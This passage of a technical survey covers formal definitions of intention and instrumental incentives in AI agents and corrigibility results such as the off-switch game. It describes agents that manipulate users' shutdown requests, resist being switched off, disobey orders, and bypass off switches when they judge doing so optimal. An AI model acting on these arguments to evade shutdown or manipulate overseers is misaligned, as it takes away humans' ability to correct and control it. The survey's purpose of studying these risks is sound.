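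It isn't obvious what removing a node means, because other variables may depend on it. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, calls the definition a little ambiguous on this point and suggests forbidding the node from taking its foreseen value instead of deleting it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, avoid the problem by comparing utilities. Suppose an agent follows policy π and could have followed π' instead. Let U_{Z_π} be its utility when the variables in a set Z take the values they would have had under π. The agent intends to affect the variables in Z if

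E_π'[U_{Z_π}] ≥ E_π[U]

and no smaller set contained in Z satisfies the same inequality. The left-hand side describes an agent that switches to π' but keeps the effects that π would have had on Z. If this is at least as good as following π, those effects were the agent's reason for preferring π.

Suppose the survival of the five is worth 5 to the agent at the switch and the one person's death is worth −1. Throwing the switch is then worth 4, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the five would survive anyway, leaving the switch alone would be worth 5, which is more than 4, so the agent intends to affect their survival. If the person on the side track would die anyway, leaving the switch alone would be worth −1, which is still less than 4, so the agent doesn't intend to affect whether that person dies.

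The result for the loop depends on the choice of variables. The agent intends only the collision if the collision and the death have separate variables, but it intends the death if one variable stands for both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is appropriate when the agent can't imagine hitting the person without killing them.

Intending to affect a variable is different from intending the value it ends up with. A doctor who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient to die on the operating table, even if that happens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second definition. An agent intends to bring about a particular value if it intends to affect the variable, considers the value possible, and could get no better value under its chosen action.

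### Requirements from criminal law

Courts have had to decide what people intend for much longer than computer scientists have. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, draws on their decisions to compile twelve requirements for a definition that could apply to software. Several of them bear directly on the causal accounts:

- An agent must foresee that its action could cause the result, but the result need not be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that the shot will probably miss still intends to kill.
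- An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means. An English court found in 1960 that a defendant who had bribed a mayor to expose corruption had nonetheless intended to corrupt a public official.
- The agent's own estimates matter, even if they are wrong. Someone who plants a bomb without knowing that the police supplied a dud has the same intention as someone with a working bomb.
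- Intention doesn't depend on success.
- An agent can intend a future result of its future actions only if it is committed to taking them.
- An agent can *obliquely* intend a side effect, if it knows that the side effect is virtually certain.

Ashton's definition of *direct* intent covers results that the agent aims for. It also lets an observer infer an aim when the agent had another option that it knew was less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this as reflecting what courts do when they can't observe a defendant's thoughts. But it seems to count nearly every avoidable side effect as directly intended, which is too broad for a definition meant to explain choices. For example, the driver could have polluted less by staying at home, so on this test the driver directly intends to pollute.

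### Three steps to a definition

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues build on the 2018 definition and aim to meet most of Ashton's requirements, leaving out oblique intent. They develop their definition in three steps.

The first definition covers an agent with a single reason for acting. The agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would become just as good once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

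Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to Bob and the garage 4, so the fire leaves him 6 better off than doing nothing. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10, which is more than 6, so he wouldn't light the fire. He therefore intends to collect the insurance. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0, and he would still light the fire. He therefore doesn't intend to destroy the car, although he knows he will.

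The definition needs a second step when an agent has several reasons for acting. Alice donates to charity because she wants to help people, to look good to her friends, and to get a tax deduction. The donation also puts her on the mailing list for a newsletter. Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 5 to her and the donation costs 6, so she would donate for any two of them but not for one alone. Donating is worth 15 − 6 = 9. If she kept her money and got one of the benefits anyway, she would have only 5, so by the first definition she intends none of them.

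Ward and colleagues therefore allow an intended outcome to be part of a larger set, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had done. If two of the benefits came whatever Alice did, keeping the money would be worth 10, which is more than 9. Every benefit belongs to such a pair, so Alice intends all three. The definition excludes the newsletter by requiring that no smaller set would be enough. Adding the newsletter to a pair of benefits makes no difference, so the newsletter is never part of a smallest set.

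The third step deals with chance. A spy in an enemy navy sends signals to a submarine, hoping to steer it into a minefield that may lie to the east or the west. If the signal gets through 80% of the time and the submarine otherwise picks a direction at random, it hits the mines 90% of the time. But in 10% of all cases it hits them by luck, and it seems wrong to say that the spy intentionally caused those hits.

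The definition therefore attaches intentions to *settings*, which are full assignments of values to the noise terms. The analyst guarantees an outcome only in some settings and looks for the smallest collection that is enough. If the spy instead always signaled the safe direction, the submarine would be destroyed only 10% of the time. Guaranteeing a hit whenever the signal gets through would raise this to 90%. Including the settings in which the signal fails would change nothing, because the submarine does the same thing in them under either policy. The smallest collection leaves them out, so the spy doesn't intentionally cause the lucky hits.

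In full, an agent following π intentionally causes the outcome of X in setting e if X belongs to a set Z, with a collection of settings w for each variable in Z and e among the settings for X, such that

E_π'[U_{Z_π|w}] ≥ E_π[U]

for some alternative policy π'. Here Z_π|w means that each variable in Z takes the value it would have had under π, but only in its own settings w. Both Z and the collections of settings must be as small as possible.

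Other researchers have since adopted the definition. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses it to distinguish deception from accidentally misleading someone. The paper assesses intent at the level of design, based on whether causing an outcome is the reason for an algorithm's architecture.

### Whose model counts

Ward and colleagues retell a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis sets out to kill his uncle. On the way he becomes so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but it would be odd to say that he intended to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

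An accurate model of the world would have a single variable for the deaths of the pedestrian and the uncle. If we judged Louis's intentions by that model, the crash would appear to serve his goal. But Louis believes they are two different people, so in his own model, running over the pedestrian does nothing to bring about his uncle's death. The definition therefore gives the right result only if the diagram represents what Louis believes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach the same result slightly differently. Given his beliefs, Louis would have preferred not to hit the pedestrian, so he did not intend the action.

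ICIs differ on this point, since they depend on how the world in fact works. A recommender could have an ICI on users' opinions without representing opinions at all, but it could not intend to change them. An analyst who wants to know a system's intentions therefore has to learn something about its beliefs or make assumptions about them. ("Inferring incentives and intentions from behaviour" describes attempts to do so with trained systems.)

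Ward and colleagues also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model. Roughly, this means the outcome would not have happened without the decision, perhaps with some other circumstances held fixed. So an agent can't intentionally cause something it believes would happen whatever it did.

### Two faults in the 2018 definition

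The 2018 definition of bringing about an outcome doesn't have this property. Ward and colleagues illustrate the problem using a video recommender that maximizes watch time. Its input includes whether each user likes comedy or drama, and it can show comedy, drama or addictive content. Users watch the genre they like and anything addictive.

Now suppose that some users fall asleep with the app running, regardless of which video is playing. A user who is awake and watching adds one hour of watch time, and a sleeping user adds eight. The recommender intends to affect watch time, and the best value watch time can take is eight hours. By the 2018 definition, it therefore intends to bring about eight hours of watching, an outcome it can't influence. It also doesn't intend the one hour from users who are awake, because eight hours would be better, even though that hour is the only reason to prefer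 one video to another.

Under the newer definition, the recommender intentionally causes awake users to watch for an hour, because if they were going to watch anyway, it could show them anything. Sleeping users "watch" under every policy, so the recommender doesn't intentionally cause them to.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner knew that requiring the best possible outcome is awkward when chance plays a large part. They remark that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes, rather than intends, to win the jackpot, and might be happy with any large prize. Their first definition, of intending to affect a variable, survives the criticism. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent that intends to affect a variable also intentionally causes at least one of its outcomes.

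### Adding and subtracting influence

Carey observes that the question behind these definitions can also run the other way. One can ask whether a worse policy would catch up with the agent's policy if it gained that policy's influence on certain variables, or whether the agent's policy would fall to the level of the worse one if it lost that influence. Let π be the agent's policy and π' an alternative with E_π'[U] < E_π[U]. There is *additive intent* to influence the variables in a set Z if

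E_π'[U_{Z_π}] ≥ E_π[U]

and *subtractive intent* if

E_π[U_{Z_π'}] ≤ E_π'[U].

In both cases, no smaller set may satisfy the inequality, and the agent intends to influence every variable in Z. Carey treats the 2018 and 2024 definitions as equivalent to additive intent. Subtractive intent is new, though it resembles a legal test quoted in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025). Under that test, agents intend an effect if they would consider the action a failure without it.

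In the effort example, choosing D = 0 gives the agent a utility of 20, while putting all its effort into quality would give it 10.

| Variable | Utility of D = 10 if the variable were as D = 0 leaves it (additive intent requires at least 20) | Utility of D = 0 if the variable were as D = 10 leaves it (subtractive intent requires at most 10) | Does the agent intend to influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
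| Quality | 0 | 30 | No |
| Quantity | 30 | 0 | Yes |

Both versions single out quantity, whichever alternative division of effort the agent's choice is compared with. The ICI grouped the two variables together because it tests only whether utility would differ. Changing quality raises the agent's utility from 20 to 30, but that difference could not explain the agent's choice.

Intention also gives a sensible result for the recommender of political posts when agitation adds only one click. The system has an ICI on opinion, but it shows apolitical posts and doesn't agitate users. In this case, political posts average 3.5 clicks and apolitical posts average 4. If political posts left users as calm as apolitical ones do, they would average 3, so the system would still choose apolitical posts. Keeping users calm is therefore not part of its reason for choosing them.

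The two versions can disagree when one influence is a backup for another. Suppose a robot charges its main and spare batteries in a single session, which lowers its utility by 10. The main battery lets it do work worth 100, and if the main battery is flat, the spare lets it do work worth 60. Charging is therefore worth 90, and not charging is worth 0. If the main battery were full anyway, not charging would be worth 100, more than the 90 from charging, so the robot has additive intent to charge the main battery. If only the spare were full anyway, not charging would be worth just 60, so the robot has no additive intent to charge the spare. Charging would still be worth more than 0 if the robot lost only one battery, but not if it lost both, so it has subtractive intent to charge the two together. Additive intent seems closer to the ordinary meaning of a reason here, since the robot would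 have charged its batteries even without a spare.

Carey points out that subtractive intent is the closer of the two to an ICI. Both depend on what would happen under the agent's policy if a variable behaved as it would have under an alternative. For an ICI, any change in utility is enough, while subtractive intent requires utility to fall all the way to what the alternative would have achieved.

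### What the graph can show

The effort example suggests that intentions are more informative than ICIs, but this advantage disappears if the analyst has only a graph. Ward and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an intention to cause an outcome of X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to utility, which is also the criterion for an ICI. Carey proves the same result for additive and subtractive intent.

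The argument is similar to the one for ICIs. Without such a path, guaranteeing the value of X changes nothing that the agent cares about, so X never belongs to a smallest set. If there is such a path, the copying model that produced an ICI also produces an intention. In that model the agent chooses 1, but choosing 0 would do just as well if X were guaranteed to be 1, so the agent intends X to be 1.

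In the effort example, quality and quantity both lie on a path from the decision to utility. An analyst with only the graph must count both as possible intentions, so the possible intentions are the same as the possible ICIs. To rule out quality as an intention, the analyst must know the agent's weights and how the agent believes effort affects quality and quantity.

Even once the numbers are known, an agent can have an ICI without an intention, or an intention without an ICI. The agent in the effort example has an ICI on quality but does not intend to influence it. The video recommender is an example of the reverse, which is possible because an ICI must hold under every optimal policy, while an intention belongs to the policy the agent actually follows.

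### Intending only what the principal values

Suppose we replace the list of incentives in the valued-variables test with a list of intentions. An agent would then be aligned if it intends only what its principal cares about.

This test does better than the original when the agent and its principal want opposite things. The robot that leaves the warehouse open and one that locks it both have an ICI on the lock. But Ward and colleagues' definition applies to outcomes as well as variables, and the disobedient robot intends the door to be unlocked, which its principal doesn't want. If the principal lists valued outcomes instead of valued variables, this robot fails the test.

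The agent that splits its effort badly still passes the test, because it intends high quantity and its principal also likes high quantity. Yet this agent gives the principal the worst result available. A perfect servant would put all its effort into quality, and would intend high quality but not high quantity. Comparing the two agents' intentions would therefore expose the problem, but only to an analyst who already knew how the principal weighs quality against quantity.

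Another difficulty is how to treat the means to a goal. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that, to fetch coffee, has to get coffee beans, operate the espresso machine, and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. If the result of any of these steps were already guaranteed, the robot could leave that step out of its plan, so it intends all of them. This satisfies Ashton's requirement about means, and it is why Ward and colleagues regard intention as a way of capturing instrumental goals.

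The two readings of "values" therefore cause the same problem here as they did for ICIs. The robot fails the test on the narrow reading just for getting the beans. On the broad reading, it passes even when it fights off its overseer, unless the principal has listed resisting shutdown as a bad outcome.

The test can also miss a difference between two policies. If no users fall asleep, matching each user's taste and showing everyone addictive content are both optimal policies for the video recommender. Everyone watches under either policy, and in both cases the recommender intends that users watch. If the principal values watching, both policies satisfy the rule, although presumably only the first is good for users.

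Part of the trouble is that the diagram has no variable for what addictive content does to people. Suppose we add one, a craving that addictive content creates and that makes users watch whatever appears next. If users were going to have the craving anyway, the recommender could show them content that didn't match their taste and they would still watch. So the recommender intends to create the craving under the addictive policy but not under the matching policy. A principal who saw the craving on the list would have reason to reject the addictive policy.

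There is no ICI on the craving, however. Under the matching policy, which is also optimal, users watch with or without the craving, so changing it would make no difference. An analyst who relied on ICIs would leave the craving off the list, and the system could then exploit it. Intentions therefore have an advantage over ICIs when an analyst is examining one particular system. The example also counts against the second premise of the argument for the valued-variables test, that ICIs identify every place where an optimal agent changes the world to serve its utility. The graph would still have shown the risk, since it contains a path from the decision through the craving to watch time.

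### Which alternatives count

Every definition since 2018 compares the agent's choice with a set of alternatives, and different sets can yield different intentions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of an agent who can save George, save both Tom and Jim, or do nothing. The agent values each life at 10, and the effort of any rescue subtracts 1. Saving Tom and Jim would also ruin a new pair of shoes, which subtracts another 10.5. Saving George is therefore worth 9, saving Tom and Jim 8.5, and doing nothing 0, so the agent saves George.

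If doing nothing is the only alternative considered, the agent intends to save George and has no intention regarding the shoes, which would also have stayed clean if it had done nothing. If saving Tom and Jim is also considered, the agent intends to keep the shoes clean as well, because that rescue would be worth 19 if it left them clean. This less admirable motive appears only when the agent's choice is compared with what it should have done.

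Including every alternative in the comparison can hide some of an agent's reasons. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Daniel can fund a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics or one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme costs 1 to run. He chooses the first, which is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. If the 5 schools alone were guaranteed support anyway, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, and he would switch to it. Guaranteeing only the 4 clinics would not change his choice. When the comparison includes all the alternatives, he therefore counts as intending to support only schools. When it includes only doing nothing, he counts as intending to support both, which is the more natural description.

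One objection is that modellers can determine which intentions an agent is found to have by choosing which alternatives to include. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that there are principled choices, such as the default action and the action that is best for society. They also accept that people may disagree about the right model. For a test of alignment, the obvious alternative to include is whatever the principal would have wanted the agent to do. Each intention then explains why the agent acted as it did instead of doing what its principal wanted.

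Comparing an agent's policy with the one its principal wanted may not reveal what the agent intended. Suppose the principal of the video recommender wants it to match users' tastes, but it shows them addictive content instead. The two policies are equally good for the recommender, so it has no preference between them that an intended influence could explain. Carey's condition excludes this comparison because it requires the alternative to be strictly worse. To detect an intention to create a craving, the analyst has to compare the addictive policy with one that is worse for the recommender, such as showing users content they don't like.

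### Foreseen side effects

All these definitions except Ashton's leave out side effects, even ones the agent knows will happen. Ashton considers a plane owner who plants a bomb on the plane to collect the insurance. The payout is worth 100 to the owner, and going shopping instead is worth 1. Suppose the owner counts the passengers' deaths as a loss of 98, so planting the bomb is worth 2 and the owner does it. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, shopping would be worth 101 and the owner would choose it, so the owner intends to collect the insurance. If the passengers were going to die anyway, shopping would be worth −97 and the owner would still plant the bomb, so the owner doesn't intend their deaths.

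A test that looks only at intentions would overlook those deaths, even if they were the one thing the principal cared about.

Ward and colleagues deliberately leave out such effects because they want to identify the reasons for a choice. The passengers' deaths are not among the owner's reasons, so a definition that included them would explain the decision less well. Whether the owner deserves blame is a separate question. On this view, a complete assessment of an agent needs a separate account of side effects as well as an account of intentions (see "Harm to what the principal values without any incentive").

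Ashton responds by adding oblique intent to the causal definitions. An agent that intends some result also obliquely intends a side effect if the side effect's probability exceeds a threshold C, either given the action or given that the intended result occurs. The second condition matters when a plan is likely to fail. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, the passengers will probably survive. But if the owner's plan succeeds, they will certainly die, so the owner obliquely intends their deaths.

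This calculation uses the agent's utility function only to identify an intended result, so it may be easier to apply than direct intent. But it depends on how the analyst describes the side effect. For example, a recommender might show political posts purely because users enjoy them, and agitate half of its users as a side effect. The chance that any given user becomes agitated is 50%, well short of virtual certainty, but the chance that at least one of twenty users does is over 99.999%. The recommender therefore obliquely intends to agitate someone, but not any particular user.

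Oblique intent also covers many results that nobody objects to. By Ashton's definition, the plane owner obliquely intends not to go shopping. A patient who has a rotten tooth pulled obliquely intends the pain, and a surgeon who performs a risky operation to save a life may obliquely intend serious injury. Separate legal doctrines excuse some of these cases. The legal scholar J. C. Smith proposed an exception under which people can't obliquely intend a result that it is their purpose to avoid. It would cover a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury but that the fire would kill the child.

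If the alignment rule covered oblique intentions as well as direct ones, an agent that treated the passengers the way the plane owner does would be classified as misaligned. So would a robot dentist, since no patient values the pain. Excusing the dentist requires judging that a healthy mouth is worth some pain, and the valued-variables test was supposed to avoid that kind of weighing.

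## Incentives that remain when agent and principal share a utility function

Most of the agents that have wrongly passed the valued-variables test so far had different goals from their principal. Suppose instead that the agent maximizes the principal's utility function, so that U_A = U_P. Its incentives still aren't limited to the things the principal values for their own sake, because an instrumental control incentive (ICI) can arise on any variable that lies on a path from the decision to utility. Changing the utility function can change where those paths end, but it doesn't remove the variables along the way.

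The robot that sharpened its saw shared its principal's goal of cutting planks and still had an ICI on the saw. Similarly, an assistant that manages a charity clinic may care only about how many patients the clinic treats, just as its principal does. It can still have an ICI on the clinic's money, the computing power it uses for scheduling, the principal's beliefs about a plan that needs her signature, and its own continued running, none of which the principal wants for its own sake.

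### A chatbot with its user's utility function

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse a case in which the means is the principal's own instruction. It is the full version of the chatbot example in "Direction and strength of influence", where the user is equally likely to benefit from a conversation (L = 1) or not (L = 0). Now the chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user (M = 1) or not (M = 0). The user's request is

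H = M xor L

This means H equals L if the chatbot doesn't manipulate the user, and is the opposite of L if it does. H = 1 is a request to continue, and H = 0 is a request to stop. After seeing the request, the chatbot keeps running (S = 1) or shuts down (S = 0). The user's utility is S × (2L − 1), as before, and here the chatbot shares it.

| Chatbot's policy | Average utility | Average if the request were as under the other choice of M |
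|---|---|---|
| Don't manipulate, then obey | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Manipulate, then do the opposite | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Don't manipulate, then do the opposite | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Manipulate, then obey | −1/2 | 1/2 |

A chatbot that ignores the request averages a utility of 0, so the first two policies are the best available. Under both, the chatbot runs exactly when the user benefits. The respectful chatbot does this by following an accurate request, while the manipulative one makes every request wrong and then does the opposite of what the user requests.

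To check for an ICI, we replace the request with the one the user would have made under the other choice of M and keep everything else the same. The respectful chatbot would then obey requests that are always wrong, running when the user doesn't benefit and shutting down when the user does, for an average of −1/2. The manipulative chatbot would get the same average because it would reverse requests that are always right. Carey extends the definition to agents with several decisions by examining one decision at a time while holding the rules for the others fixed. Under this definition, every optimal policy gives the chatbot an ICI on the user's request when it chooses M.

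Switching from incentives to intentions doesn't separate the two chatbots either if the analyst only lists the variables each one intends to influence. Each would do badly if it made the other choice of M and then treated the request in its usual way, but would recover its 1/2 if the request stayed as its actual choice had left it. So both intend to influence the request. The analyst has to look at outcomes to see that the respectful chatbot intends the request to be right and the manipulative one intends it to be wrong.

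### The dilemma over "values"

The user in this model cares whether the chatbot runs when a conversation would help, and cares about the request only as a means to that. Both chatbots therefore fail the test on the narrow reading of "values", which leaves out means. The respectful one achieves the best possible result and does what it is told, but it fails for the same reason as the robot with the saw.

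On the broad reading, which includes means, every agent with U_A = U_P passes the test, including both chatbots. The test therefore cannot be used to distinguish respectful from manipulative behavior in such agents.

The model so far leaves out that most people would object to being manipulated even if the conversation went well. We can add this objection to the shared utility by subtracting 0.1 whenever the chatbot manipulates the user. The manipulative policy then earns only 0.4, and the respectful one is the only optimal policy. But the ICI on the request remains, because the respectful chatbot's utility would still fall from 1/2 to −1/2 if the request were wrong. A narrow test would therefore still reject this chatbot.

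The user gets 1/2 from either chatbot on the original utility function, so one could accept the broad reading and say that perhaps neither chatbot is better. Whether that is right depends on what happens when part of the model is wrong. Suppose the attempt at manipulation fails and the user makes an accurate request anyway. The manipulative chatbot reverses the request, and the user's average utility falls from 1/2 to −1/2. The user still gets 1/2 from the respectful chatbot.

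### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt look for conditions on the agent's behaviour that protect the human, whatever the agent's incentives are. They set zero utility for the human at a neutral level and call a policy beneficial if its expected utility for the human is at least zero. Three conditions together guarantee that a policy is beneficial.

- *Obedience*: the agent shuts down whenever the human asks it to. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The intervention matters, because the agent must obey even requests that would not normally occur.
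- *Vigilance*: the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what the human can observe, letting the agent continue has lower expected utility than shutting it down. A vigilant human may also ask for shutdown when it isn't needed.
- *Caution*: shutting the agent down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least zero, i.e. E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. The proof that such an agent is beneficial divides the situations the human might observe into two groups. In the first, continuing would be worse than shutdown, so a vigilant human asks for shutdown, an obedient agent complies, and the human gets the utility of shutdown. In the second, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. On average, then, the human does at least as well as if the agent had shut down, and caution ensures that the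 average utility of shutdown is not below zero.

Caution rules out a case in which an obedient assistant harms a vigilant user. Suppose an assistant makes itself indispensable, so that shutting it down would leave its user with a utility of −10, and then provides a service that leaves the user at −5. A vigilant user lets it continue, because −5 is better than −10. The assistant would have obeyed an order to stop, but the user never gives one and ends up 5 below the neutral level.

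In the chatbot example shutdown always gives 0, so every policy is cautious and only the other two conditions matter.

| Chatbot's policy | Obedient? | Is the user vigilant? | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't manipulate, then obey | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
| Manipulate, then do the opposite | No | Yes | 1/2 |
| Don't manipulate, then do the opposite | No | Yes | −1/2 |
| Manipulate, then obey | Yes | No | −1/2 |

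In the second row, the user counts as vigilant even though the chatbot is manipulative, because the chatbot never runs when running would do harm and so the user never needs to ask for shutdown. In the last row, the chatbot runs exactly when it shouldn't, and the manipulated user asks it to continue.

These conditions don't rule out every kind of manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human might let it continue because the combined outcome is good. An agent might even manipulate someone into being vigilant. Earlier proposals for corrigible systems, which accept correction from their operators, required that the agent not *attempt* to manipulate anyone, which would need a definition of intention. Carey and Everitt prefer to define their conditions by behaviour, which an outsider can test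 without access to the agent's internals.

### Agents that stop without being asked

Constant supervision is often impractical, so a designer might prefer an agent that recognises for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for the human than shutting down. Much the same proof as before shows that a cautious, shutdown-aligned agent is beneficial. All shutdown-instructable agents are shutdown aligned, but the reverse doesn't hold. The manipulative chatbot is shutdown aligned because it always stops when the user would want it to, but it does this by disobeying instructions.

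Under some conditions, a shutdown-aligned agent does have to let the human decide. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent obeys the requests that actually arise and ensures the human's vigilance if it is cautious, can shut itself down reliably, doesn't shut down every time, and is uncertain enough about the human's values. It is uncertain enough if, whenever the human asks it to stop or fails to be vigilant, it considers it possible that stopping is right. The manipulative chatbot doesn't meet this last condition because, having manipulated the user, it knows that a request to stop is mistaken.

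The difference between the two kinds of agent matters most if the human's values change. Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2020 that people want corrigible systems because such systems are *non-obstructive*. Roughly, for any of a range of values the human might come to hold, and the requests they would then make, the human would do at least as well with the agent as by shutting it down.

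Suppose the chatbot's user no longer cares about the benefits of conversation and only wants to be obeyed. One way to write this is U = S × (2H − 1), so that running is worth 1 if the user asked for it and −1 if the user asked the chatbot to stop. The respectful chatbot, following the same policy as before, still gives this user 1/2. The manipulative one runs only when the user asked it to stop, which happens half of the time, and gives the user −1/2. Shutting it down would give the user 0, so the manipulative chatbot is obstructive.

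Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is non-obstructive for all changes that preserve the human's vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. One direction follows from the proof above. For the other, suppose the agent disobeys one request in a million. Under some utility function, that one lapse causes such a large loss that the human would have been better off without the agent. The same construction works for a lapse in vigilance. The theorem does not require caution, since an indispensable agent can still be better than shutdown.

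The result explains why the conditions are so strict, but their strictness also makes them hard to meet. Carey and Everitt expect that existing methods will sometimes fail to guarantee vigilance. Another difficulty is that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. Designers who could write that function down could have the agent maximize it directly, and would have much less need for instructions. Other methods try to remove the agent's incentive to influence the instruction (see "Designing objectives that remove unwanted incentives").

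### The off-switch game

An agent might share its principal's utility function without knowing everything about it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell et al. (2016) argue that this uncertainty gives a robot a reason not to bypass its off switch. Their game is an assistance game, in which a human and a machine share a payoff that only the human fully knows. The robot can take an action at once, bypassing the switch; propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch; or switch itself off.

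Suppose the action is worth +3 or −1 to the human with equal probability, and only the human knows which. Acting at once is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. The robot therefore waits, and gains 0.5 over its next best option.

For a human who always chooses correctly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for this gain. If U_a is the utility of the action, the gain from waiting is the smaller of

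E[U_a | U_a > 0] × Pr(U_a > 0) and E[−U_a | U_a < 0] × Pr(U_a < 0)

In the example, waiting gains the robot 1.5 over switching off and 0.5 over acting at once. Neither gain can be negative, and both are positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's choice helps the robot in the same way as an observation, by revealing whether the action is good. If a coin flip replaced the human, it would reveal nothing, so waiting would be worth only 0.5 and the robot would act at once.

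The robot still has an ICI on whether the switch works. If the robot waited but the switch were disabled, as it would be if the robot acted at once, the average would fall from 1.5 to 1. An incentive list has the same entry for this robot, which gains from keeping its switch working, as for the warehouse robot in "What an agent gains by influencing", which gained from disabling its switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that an off switch can be useful even if the robot knows the human's utility function exactly, because the human may know something about the world that the robot doesn't and may see that the robot's well-meant plan would be disastrous.

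### Human error and mistaken beliefs

Suppose the human makes a mistake with probability e, either pressing the switch when the action is good or failing to press it when the action is bad. Waiting is then worth 1.5 − 2e, which is less than 1 if e is above 25%. This threshold is lower if the robot is more confident that the action is good.

| Robot's probability that the action is worth +3 | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Error rate above which the robot bypasses the switch |
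|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 90% | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.6% |
| 99% | 2.96 | 2.97 | 0.3% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern with a more realistic model of error, in which people make more mistakes when little is at stake. A robot that is completely certain of the action's value defers only to a human who never errs. They don't always regard this as a fault, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot can also be too uncertain to be useful, because it keeps stopping to ask what people want. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) therefore describes the result as a fine balance.

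The trade-off extends to orders of every kind. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them what its owner wants. The paper proves that following every order is the best policy if and only if the owner's orders are always optimal. Otherwise, the robot can serve its owner better by sometimes disobeying, and as it learns more, it ends up following only the optimal orders.

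All this assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. Suppose the robot is sure that its action is worth +3 to the human, when there is only a 10% chance of that and a 90% chance that it is worth −1. If there is any possibility that the human will press the switch by mistake, the robot bypasses it, because it wants what the human wants and is sure the action will help. The human then gets an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6, whereas waiting for a nearly reliable human would have been worth about 0.3.

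Milli and colleagues simulate a version of this mistake in which the robot's model leaves out some features its owner cares about. A car's model might include speed and fuel but not comfort. An order to slow down on a bumpy road would then make little sense under any preferences the car considers possible, so the car would treat the order as an error. They find that a robot with missing features is less obedient than it should be and can do worse than one that follows every order. Extra, irrelevant features make the robot more obedient and do little damage. Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot first obey a fixed number of orders while it checks whether its model can explain them, and continue obeying if the model often can't. In their simulations with missing features, ten such orders were enough to improve on a robot that never checked.

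An agent's uncertainty does not protect against errors in things the agent is not uncertain about. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and a safe one is worth 1. The human's preference θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One system in ten has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ instead. This system is properly uncertain about θ, but it calculates a higher value for the risky action in both cases, so no instruction can change its choice. In 5% of cases, the system has the error and θ is 1. These cases alone lower the human's average by 2.5, and the other 95% can raise it by at most 1.9, so the human loses on average whatever orders they give.

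Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the faulty system decides for itself whether to follow it. If the designers hard-code the system to obey the command, the human can order the safe action and then shut the system down if it disobeys. The payoff is 1 for the nine in ten systems that work and 0 for the one that is faulty, which averages 0.9. But if the faulty system can avoid reaching the point where it would receive the command, the losses return.

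Carey and Everitt construct a related example in which manipulation yields slightly more utility than honesty if the agent correctly predicts how the manipulation will distort what people report. When it predicts wrongly, its expected utility is −2/3. An agent that doesn't manipulate and does as it is told gets 2/3 either way.

### When the human knows less than the machine

An AI system can have good reason to bypass its off switch even if nobody makes a mistake. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely,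 and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth the following to both parties:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. The user's best rule is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. But the assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and requesting permission only for modern code. The user's rule stays the same, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the only optimal arrangement, and the assistant bypasses the user half the time.

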